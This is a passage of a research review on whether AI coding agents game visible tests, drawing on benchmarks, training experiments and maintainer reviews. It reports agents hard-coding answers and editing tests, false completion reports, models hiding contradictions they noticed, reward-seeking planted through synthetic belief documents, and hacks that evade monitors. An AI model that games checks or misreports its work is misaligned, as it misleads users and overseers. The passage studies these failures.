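Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, apply the term "reward hacking" much more freely. Their 30 tasks ask agents to build whole systems, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then combine the features in ways that the specification already requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The measure is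 the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = s(visible) − s(hidden)

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap above zero as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests.

Across about 2,000 runs, nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. The gap never exceeded 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on tasks of over 25,000 lines. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though individual tasks varied widely around that trend. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably shrink the gap.

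The most common failure would also make the code harder to maintain. Agents wrote separate code for each database feature, with no shared record of which tables and columns a query used. Like the shop's three copies of the tax rule, each piece worked by itself, but problems appeared when something involved several of them at once. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

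Deliberate exploits were rare. In the worst case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) instead stored the answers to the visible tests, and passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it discarded the genuine compiler. The pressure to raise the visible score therefore came partly from software outside the model.

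The gap is weaker evidence for the proxy explanation than its name suggests. Combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so an honest agent of limited skill would also show a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as the capability explanation predicts, although their visible scores were about as good as those of stronger models. Zhao and colleagues write that the separate database features did not come from deliberate hacking.

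In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added visible tests that combined features and left the hidden tests unchanged. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently do the work when visible tests checked it. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others, and lack of skill is the more likely explanation for those tasks.

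Zhao and colleagues found the same problem even in a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human guidance, using a respected suite of over 900 test programs to check the work. The compiler passed 97.8% of the researchers' visible tests and 83.3% of their hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted invalid programs. The suite had checked only that valid programs ran correctly, and apparently neither the model nor its supervisors had checked anything else.

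*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a later replication of the table experiment. The researchers had coding agents build, extend or tune other AI agents, again using GPT-5.5 along with newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the building and extending tasks, the coding agent saw its results on two sample cases, and the researchers then scored its work on six others. Of the 50 building runs, 11 finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the sample cases, and those 11 averaged 9.9 on the other six. Of the 33 extending runs that delivered anything, 28 left some of the new capabilities absent, incomplete or never called. The capabilities that were never called closely resemble the unused library.

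Some visible feedback was still much better than none. On two building tasks, providing two sample cases instead of none raised the average score by 34 and 29 points. Two more cases added nothing on one task and lowered the average on the other from 33.5 to 15.2, though with only three runs per setting this could be noise. Telling the models to write extra cases and test the finished agent from end to end made little difference. If vague requests were the main problem, this instruction would probably have helped more. But even the best model averaged only 19 points on the building tasks, so many of them were probably too hard for all the models.

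*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that, depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible check failed hidden ones. Further rounds of feedback could not have helped, because no visible test failed. The same limit applies to maintainability in nearly every project, because the visible tests don't check whether code is easy to maintain.

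### Tests that contradict the instructions

In all these experiments the tests were correct but incomplete. When tests are wrong, agents must choose between following what the user wrote and passing the tests, and that choice is easier to interpret.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and let them read and edit the tests. They held back up to ten tests per problem and used AI judges and human reviewers to look for cheating. Explicit cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded expected answers on 0.7% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI never did, though it altered the tests once. The other nine problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex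 hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. These rates are much higher, but nine problems is a small sample, and some of them had almost no honest way to pass.

On 20.7% of the sound problems, Claude Code did something subtler and submitted a rule of thumb that worked for many inputs but didn't solve the problem in general. Three of these solutions also passed the hidden tests, so hidden tests can miss this behavior.

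Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, deliberately created such conflicts by changing tests in two existing benchmarks so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the written specification. They told the agents to stop and report any flawed test, so an agent that passed had broken its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks with one altered test value, but only 2.9% of the time on short contest problems altered in the same way.

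The conditions mattered a great deal:

- **Wording.** On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and 1% when told to stop and report flawed ones. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** When agents could submit a request for human help, GPT-5's rate on those larger tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
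- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks.

The last result explains why developers can't simply take test results away. Claude's libraries were also less complete without them, and *BackendForge* (2026) found that even sparse pass-or-fail feedback from hidden tests helped agents build working web services.

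The ImpossibleBench cheating rates should be discounted somewhat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, dropped 54 of 348 tasks from one SWE-bench set and 66 of 348 from the other because the alterations had broken the test files. Gabor and colleagues also point out that many of the recorded cheats were corrections of a wrong test. These corrections broke an explicit instruction, but a maintainer might well have wanted them.

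Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, applied the same idea to newer models, using 20 small Python tasks that each had one test contradicting the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, Alibaba's Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. Telling the agents that a human auditor would review every change had no statistically reliable effect. But when the researchers added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, there was no cheating in 280 attempts by seven models.

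This is the best evidence here that the instructions explain the behavior. The original prompt told agents to follow the specification, but it also said the task would count as done when all the tests passed. Much of what looked like agents pursuing a proxy was agents guessing which instruction mattered more, and one sentence was enough to correct that guess.

Two things limit how far this extends to maintenance. First, the tasks were single functions, and in ImpossibleBench, wording that worked almost perfectly on small problems had far less effect in large codebases. Second, technical debt rarely involves contradictory orders. In the table experiment, an agent could satisfy both the task description and the tests, and Claude did so several times. The agents that failed needed to check a requirement that the tests did not cover, and an instruction about which requirement took priority would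 not have replaced that check.

Cheating seems to be declining in some model families. In EvilGenie, Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones, although the trend across all developers was not significant. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a test of eight models on twenty tasks, concludes that early reports of reward hacking by Claude models no longer apply to recent ones. Gabor and colleagues warn that a falling rate on a fixed set of problems may only mean that models now cheat on harder problems instead. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the models in the table experiment, and success at resisting a contradictory test is weak evidence about whether these newer models would leave a library unused.

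### Agents' reports of finished work

An unused library is less of a problem if the agent says that it is unused, but the agents' closing messages in the table experiment were misleading. The GPT-5.5 agent that had produced a single file and no library reported that it had implemented "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and more. Another agent declared its component library complete, although the library only drew the controls for sorting, selection and resizing and did not implement those functions. Ma and colleagues also give a weaker example, in which the agent listed services for selection, sorting and sizing that its library did contain, but did not mention that nothing used them.

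False reports are common in ordinary use too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% had overstated what the agent had achieved. Sorting out such a problem took the user 4.3 more messages on average. In a typical case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was finished. The agent answered that all ten of its tasks were complete, but the developer's next attempt to use the feature failed because a database column was missing.

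The 37% includes claims that went beyond the agent's evidence but may have been true, and stricter counts are lower. Wang and colleagues found that the agents' own records contradicted 9 of 61 final reports. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested 14 combinations of model and harness in repositories that each offered a shortcut that made the job look finished. Most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the two worst did so twice in 12 runs. But the repositories were tiny and had one shortcut each, whereas a real session gives an agent many more chances to lose track of what it has done.

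Agents often don't know that their reports are false, because they are poor judges of their own work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that recent coding agents submit work as complete based on tests they wrote themselves, including any mistakes those tests miss. When asked whether a finished implementation was correct, models were right only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. In *FeatureArc* (2026), when agents ended a stage of work with their own tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests for the new features only 52.7% of the time.

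That excuse doesn't apply to the contradictory tests. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the three models that cheated recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 95% of cases, but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27%. The user would have received code that violated the specification, usually with no clear warning.

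## Training experiments on whether agents learn to seek the score

When tests contradicted the specification in Ozer and Nti's experiment, GPT-5.6 usually cheated and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. That comparison can't establish whether the models' rewards caused the difference, because the models also differ in size, data and much else that their makers keep private. According to the proxy explanation, rewarding a model for its score teaches it to put the score first. The most direct test is to train two copies of one model on different rewards and keep everything else the same, so that any difference in behaviour must come from the reward. Researchers can also check whether a model seeks the score more as its training progresses.

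### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* is a study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for misalignment. They studied checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed only at improving capabilities and included no safety training.

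A model may do what users want because users want it, or because the grader (the automated process that scores its work) rewards it. When the grader rewards what users want, both motives lead to the same behaviour, so Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

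To teach the checkpoint a belief, they had a language model write roughly 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. They trained the checkpoint on these documents as if they were ordinary text. One document, for example, reported that graders favour list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, over explicit loops. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the checkpoint had no AI behaviour to imitate.

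Putting the same information in a prompt would have been much simpler, but a model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and users as a test and submitted the code that users were said to prefer.

Early trials changed beliefs about one party at a time, and failed. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and started writing them. In the final design, each copy of the model therefore learns two opposite preferences. Copy 1 learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and copy 2 learns the reverse. The measure is

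gap = (rate of comprehensions in copy 1) − (rate of comprehensions in copy 2)

If copy 1 writes comprehensions 70% of the time and copy 2 does so 20% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model favoured users.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the model's choice between comprehensions and loops correctly showed each time which party it had been trained to please.

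### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

The main experiment used 14 sets of coding tasks and three style choices. Two of these, the use of comprehensions and the type of quotation marks, hardly affect maintenance. The third, whether code should catch an error and continue with a fallback value or stop at once, can matter a good deal to anyone tracing a fault later. Averaged over all three, later checkpoints favored the grader's preferred style more than earlier ones did, though the strength of the trend varied between sets of tasks.

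Later checkpoints are also more capable, so they might simply have been better at acting on whatever they had read. If so, the gaps should also have grown for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, but those gaps stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

In another, higher-stakes experiment, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other taught it the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

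| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise nearly every time. The model could evidently behave honestly, and whether it did depended largely on what it expected to score well. According to the strong form of the proxy explanation, agents can likewise write maintainable code, and whether they do depends largely on what they expect to score well. Højmark and colleagues did not test this.

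They also compared the ordinary gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in the one trained to cheat. Because both start from the same model, this is better evidence of what training does than a comparison between two companies' products. But it shows the effect of deliberately teaching a model to cheat, and ordinary training with imperfect tests may have a much smaller effect.

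One transcript, which the researchers say they hand-picked, shows how reward-seeking could create technical debt. A checkpoint found a hidden grading file that looked for a particular string-parsing pattern, so it added that pattern to its program, although it was unrelated to the task. Maintainers would have to work out what the extra code was for before they could safely delete it.

The method can miss debt that doesn't come from reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents the grader or the reward and acts on that representation. An agent that stops when the tests pass, purely out of habit, might ignore the documents and still leave three copies of the tax rule. A small gap would therefore not rule out the proxy explanation.

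The o3 run is also old by the standards of late 2026. For newer models, the paper relies on their developers' findings. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning in those episodes mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation had been helping the model earn reward. Neither finding shows whether, or how much, the released models' everyday code suffers.

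### What makes a trait spread

In reinforcement learning, a trait (any recognisable feature of the model's behaviour) spreads when attempts that show it get more reward than attempts that don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how training selects for traits, and tests it on several training pipelines. A simpler calculation can show the basic mechanism.

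Let p be the share of attempts that show the trait, r₁ the average reward of those attempts and r₀ the average reward of the rest. Suppose that each training update scales an attempt's probability up or down in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the overall average, with a small learning rate η. The share then changes by

Δp = η × p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

An agent that duplicates existing code in half of its attempts might pass the tests in 60% of those attempts, perhaps because they finish sooner, and in 50% of the others. With η = 0.1, one update then raises the share of attempts that duplicate code by 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.1, or a quarter of a percentage point. After 300 updates at the same pass rates, the agent duplicates code in about 95% of its attempts. If both kinds of attempt pass equally often, the expected change is zero, however much extra maintenance the duplication requires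 later. If attempts without duplication pass more often, duplication declines.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), rare traits spread slowly at first, and a trait that never appears can't spread at all. A trait that appears in one attempt in a thousand gains about 1/250 as much from the first update as a trait that appears in half of all attempts.

The last two factors together equal the covariance between the trait and the reward, which measures how strongly the two vary together. Evolutionary biologists use the same relationship, called the Price equation, to predict how traits change under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In its simplest experiment, the model is a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions. Each action has a hidden quality that determines its reward, and a trait that doesn't affect the reward but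 tends to go with high or low quality. Training made the trait more common when it went with high quality and less common when it went with low quality, and these changes closely followed the equation.

Technical debt could spread in the same way. Suppose an agent happens to run the tests most often in the attempts where it also silently catches every error. Running the tests leads to better patches and higher rewards, so training makes both habits more common, although silently catching errors contributes nothing. The debt would then be a by-product of training on the score, and the agent might have no representation of the score at all. The debt could still count as behavioural misalignment if the agent was able to write the better code.

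### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

An agent can earn a high reward by learning what works in each training environment, such as a particular repository with its own tests. It can also learn to ask what the grader is likely to check, and use that everywhere. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses a toy model to work out when this general strategy wins. It writes the expected reward in an environment as

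R = q × s + (1 − q) × l

where q is the probability that the model reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. With q = 0.01, s = 0.6 and l = 0.4, the expected reward is 0.402.

While s is greater than l, training raises q. Practice also improves the local skills, which raises l. If l reaches s while q is still small, training stops reinforcing reward-seeking and the model continues without it. But if q grows quickly enough, most attempts involve reasoning about reward, and the local skills get little further practice.

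The number of environments matters because a lesson about one repository's quirks rarely helps in another, whereas the habit of asking what the grader checks may help in all of them. If a fixed budget of 100,000 attempts is split evenly, an agent gets 10,000 attempts to practice the skills specific to each of 10 environments, but only 10 attempts for each of 10,000 environments. A habit that transfers perfectly can benefit from all 100,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL* accordingly hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

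In the toy model, reward-seeking wins out once the number of environments exceeds a critical value. The rarer reward-seeking is initially, the higher that value is, and *Physics of RL* finds that the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern held in simulations with up to 10,000 different environments. However, these simulations assumed that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills, and the result depends heavily on those assumptions. The post describes several of the model's simplifications as unrealistic, such as the sharp division of attempts into those that seek reward and those that don't.

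In the discussion below the post, a commenter suggested that reward-seeking might depend on skill at the particular task, in which case training shouldn't favour it. Knowing what a grader checks is of little use to an agent that can't write the program. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Organising code so that the next change is easy is also a general skill, and varied training could spread it too, but only where better organisation raises the score, which it seldom does in single bug fixes.

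*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect that Højmark and colleagues saw in o3. It applied their method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and found that this training did not make Olmo a reward-seeker. The study was a training-course project and covered only one model, but it is enough to show that the o3 result does not hold for every model. The toy model allows for both outcomes, since Olmo's training might have been less varied or its early versions might have reasoned about reward too rarely. The toy model will explain little until somebody measures those quantities in a real training run and predicts the outcome in advance.

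### Less reward hacking in agents selected on hidden scores

Selection by score can also reduce cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent rewrote another's harness while the underlying model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, stayed the same. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. It ran each working version on a set of research tasks and kept a rewrite only if it raised the grade.

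Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions of the agent on a type of task not used in the selection, speeding up small programs for graphics chips. Each agent could see how fast its program ran in isolation. The researchers then put the finished programs into the training code of real neural networks to measure how much of the speedup remained. The original agent reward-hacked in 55% of 38 test cases, the version from the middle of the run in 39%, and the final version in 32%. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years also reward-hacked in 39%. The drop from 21 cases to 12 between the original and final versions is encouraging, but the sample is small.

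The grade came from held-out data, and the agents under selection never saw those scores, so a version that merely inflated its visible scores would have gained nothing. The proxy explanation predicts less gaming when the check is better. The result is therefore evidence against a general law that optimisation makes agents cheat, but it fits the narrower claim that agents learn whatever the check rewards. The experiment also did not change the model's own training. One of the accepted changes added an instruction to every request for code, reminding the model that hidden data would determine its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. The researchers don't know which changes reduced the hacking, but this instruction could plausibly account for some of the reduction.

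The final agent's own code was also selected for its score, which did not measure maintainability. Srikanth and colleagues describe the resulting agents as complex and difficult to interpret, and say it is unclear which components improve performance and which, if any, are unused leftovers from earlier rewrites. One accepted addition was a rule to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on the test runs, they found that it had never changed a choice, because it left the ranking of the solutions the same. Anyone who maintains the code will have to read that rule and work out that it does nothing. Nobody compared the code's maintainability with that of the human-built agent, which may well also contain rules that do nothing.

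### Putting maintainability into the reward

None of these experiments rewarded a model for maintainable code, and none measured how much work its code took to change later. They therefore don't show whether such a reward would reduce technical debt, whether it would lower test scores, or whether models would learn to game it. BoostAPR did penalize large edits, but a small edit is not necessarily maintainable.

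A direct experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for passing the tests and the other for maintainability as well. Programmers, or a separate agent that stays the same throughout, would then make identical changes to both copies' code and record the time taken and the errors. If the second copy's code were easier to change, the difference in reward would be the cause. Both the proxy and capability explanations would still be possible, though, because the extra reward might have taught the model a skill it lacked.

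Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish those two explanations. Researchers could give one copy of a finished model documents in which the grader rewards code that is easy to change, and give another copy documents in which it rewards only passing tests. Neither set would include advice on writing better code. If the first copy then wrote code that was easier to maintain than the second's, the model must already have had the skill. Both sets would also have to state that users want maintainable code, since otherwise a model could infer what users want from what the grader rewards.

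The designer of a maintainability reward must also choose what to measure. A reward based on Pylint warnings would be easy to compute but would probably miss the shop's duplicated tax rule. A language model reviewer could spot the copies, but the agent could learn what the reviewer misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in monitors that look for cheating. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect, so a monitor that works early in training may miss hacks later.

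Their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from a detected hack to a separate set of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and deletes that set after training, instead of penalising the hack. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented hacks, including some the monitors had missed, and the models still learned the intended tasks. Poor design would be harder to handle this way because it is a matter of degree, so a monitor would need some threshold for flagging it.

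A reward based on the work required for an actual later change would probably be the hardest to game. After the agent submits a patch, a second agent would receive a request that the first could not have foreseen, and the first agent's reward would depend partly on how much work the second one needed. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this would make the first agent more like a contractor than an employee. Each training attempt would require at least one more full agent run, and the reward would be noisy because a single follow-up request tests only a small part of the design.

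## Maintainers' reviews of patches that pass the tests

Rewarding maintainable code requires a judge, and a project's maintainers are an obvious choice because they know its conventions and have to work with whatever gets merged. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had maintainers review agents' patches without telling them who or what had written each one.

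### Four maintainers and 343 patches

The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for unfair tests. Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The others work on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. The four reviewed 296 patches by agents running five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and 31 that had failed were included to check whether the tests fail good patches. The tests had done this on only one of 27 issues, so the main analysis counts every failing patch as one that maintainers would refuse.

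These were mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged for such issues. The reviewers knew only that people had written some of the patches. They reviewed each patch on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood at the time, and either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason.

Knowing who wrote a patch can sway a reviewer. In the experiment behind *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), participants chose between two fixes for a security flaw, both written by language models, and were then told that a person had written one of them. Most ignored the information, but some switched to the fix described as human-written. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares pull requests within the same repositories. Agents' pull requests that disclosed an agent's involvement were merged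 10.4 percentage points less often than human ones, and those that did not disclose it were merged 4.0 points less often. The disclosed and undisclosed pull requests may differ in other ways, but merge rates from everyday projects clearly reflect more than the quality of the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which most rejections of agents' pull requests came from reviewers abandoning them, duplicates, and failing builds or tests.

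### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their projects had once merged. METR treats this as a measure of how strict and inconsistent reviewers are, and divides every merge rate by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is

34% ÷ 68% = 50%

Test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

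Merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and would have had its patch merged on about 23%, or 33% with the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after the adjustment.

The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. The study's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with one of 81%, so there would be a gap anywhere in that range.

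A bigger problem is that the study compared finished human patches with agents' first attempts. The humans could revise their patches after feedback, and the sample excludes human patches that were never merged. Maintainers might also have recognised a patch that was already in their project, or guessed from a patch's style that an agent had written it. Both would make agents look worse by comparison. In the agents' favour, the researchers removed leftover debugging files and told reviewers to ignore missing tests.

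Reviewers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way there. Even when the researchers counted every patch above that threshold as a success, the agents' adjusted scores were about half their test scores. Reviewers' objections to minor details therefore can't explain much of the gap.

### What the reviewers objected to

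Reviewers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the issue or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for instance verbose or inconsistent with the project's standards. Only the last reason is directly about maintainability. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the study as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul notes that breaking other code was rarely the reason. The 24-point gap therefore partly measures bugs that the tests missed, and not all of it is technical debt.

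The models' patches failed for different reasons. Claude Opus 4 had many fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more that failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, with 61 passing patches against 60 and 63, but its code quality was substantially worse. Selection can't explain this difference, since the models worked on the same issues and the same people reviewed the results.

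Ritter also thinks that good style is largely a matter of the maintainer's opinion. The human baseline corrects for some of this, because maintainers rejected human code for the same reasons, but it can't correct for a dislike of habits that only agents have.

### Whether the gap is growing

Test scores rose faster than merge rates, but the evidence for this trend is weak. It would be worrying if it continued, because benchmarks would overstate each new model's usefulness by more than they did the previous one's. In the table below, standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

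| Patches counted | Average gap, points | Extra yearly rise in test scores, points |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

A model counts as "leading" if it was the best available when it came out, which excludes GPT-5. Without GPT-5, the trend is less than half as steep and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for scikit-learn has the opposite sign, but the gap itself appears in every row.

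*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that merge rates did not rise at all during 2025. Its author fitted several curves to the five merge rates, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its rate from the rest. A flat line had a smaller error than a rising one (0.0100 against 0.0129). Five data points are too few to support that conclusion, and commenters replied that a series of only flagship models would probably have shown a clearer rise.

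Static analysis of later models also gives little sign of improvement. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6 on 71 bug fixes that both had completed, and two DeepSeek models on 56. The newer models solved more tasks, but neither of the two analysis tools found a significant difference in quality. One of the tools gave the older and newer models' patches the same result on most tasks, so it may not be sensitive enough for fixes this small.

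### Why the study doesn't establish a lack of skill

METR says it is not claiming a capability limit, and thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the remaining quality problems. The agents had one attempt and no feedback. The reviewers worked without the automatic tests and style checks (continuous integration) that a project normally runs on every pull request. The study used one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

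The low merge rates are weak evidence for the capability explanation, because they count an agent that would have fixed its code after one reviewer comment the same as an agent that couldn't have. If better prompts would solve most of the problems, that would favor the instruction explanation most, but the study didn't vary the prompts, so this remains a guess. A vague request is also only a partial excuse, because a project's conventions are visible in the surrounding files, and an agent that has read them has much of the context it needs. The proxy explanation fits the results too, since agents did well on what the tests checked and worse on what they didn't, but the results don't distinguish it from the other two explanations.

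An earlier and much smaller review gives some reason to doubt that asking is enough. In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large, mature projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then examined 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and two had other quality problems. Three also had formatting or similar problems, although the prompt had told the agent to run any automatic style checks the project provided.

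One of those four patches added a function for cutting up text without splitting an emoji. The patch passed all 26 tests, but the agent ignored the project's existing function for counting such characters and wrote its own, duplicating logic as in the example of the shop's copied tax rule. It also added some redundant checks.

Staff estimated that each passing patch would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original tasks took on average. In technical debt terms, this is an estimate of the principal. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, knew that an agent had written the code, and had no human baseline. The tasks were also far larger than those in the March study. Human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in March. The change from "none mergeable" to "roughly half rejected" therefore doesn't measure progress.

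### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with 2026 models. METR's *Notes*, its running list of research updates, included no follow-up as of mid-November. Two other kinds of study cover newer models, but both replace the blind reviewer with a cheaper method of assessment.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, each with a list of criteria applied by tests and language models. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% in October, on a revised version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives zero to runs flagged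 for unfair use of the internet. The two scores are therefore not quite comparable, but newer models seem to meet maintainers' stated standards more often.

The agents in this benchmark received each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, so missing instructions are less likely to explain their failures. The agents may still have failed because they lacked the ability, since a patch that doesn't work also scores zero.

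In one task, the agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. This doesn't affect the output now, but if a programmer later changes the function to write to a log file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen. Sending all the lines through the function is no harder, so the flaw is unlikely to come from a lack of coding skill, though the model may not have accounted for future changes at all.

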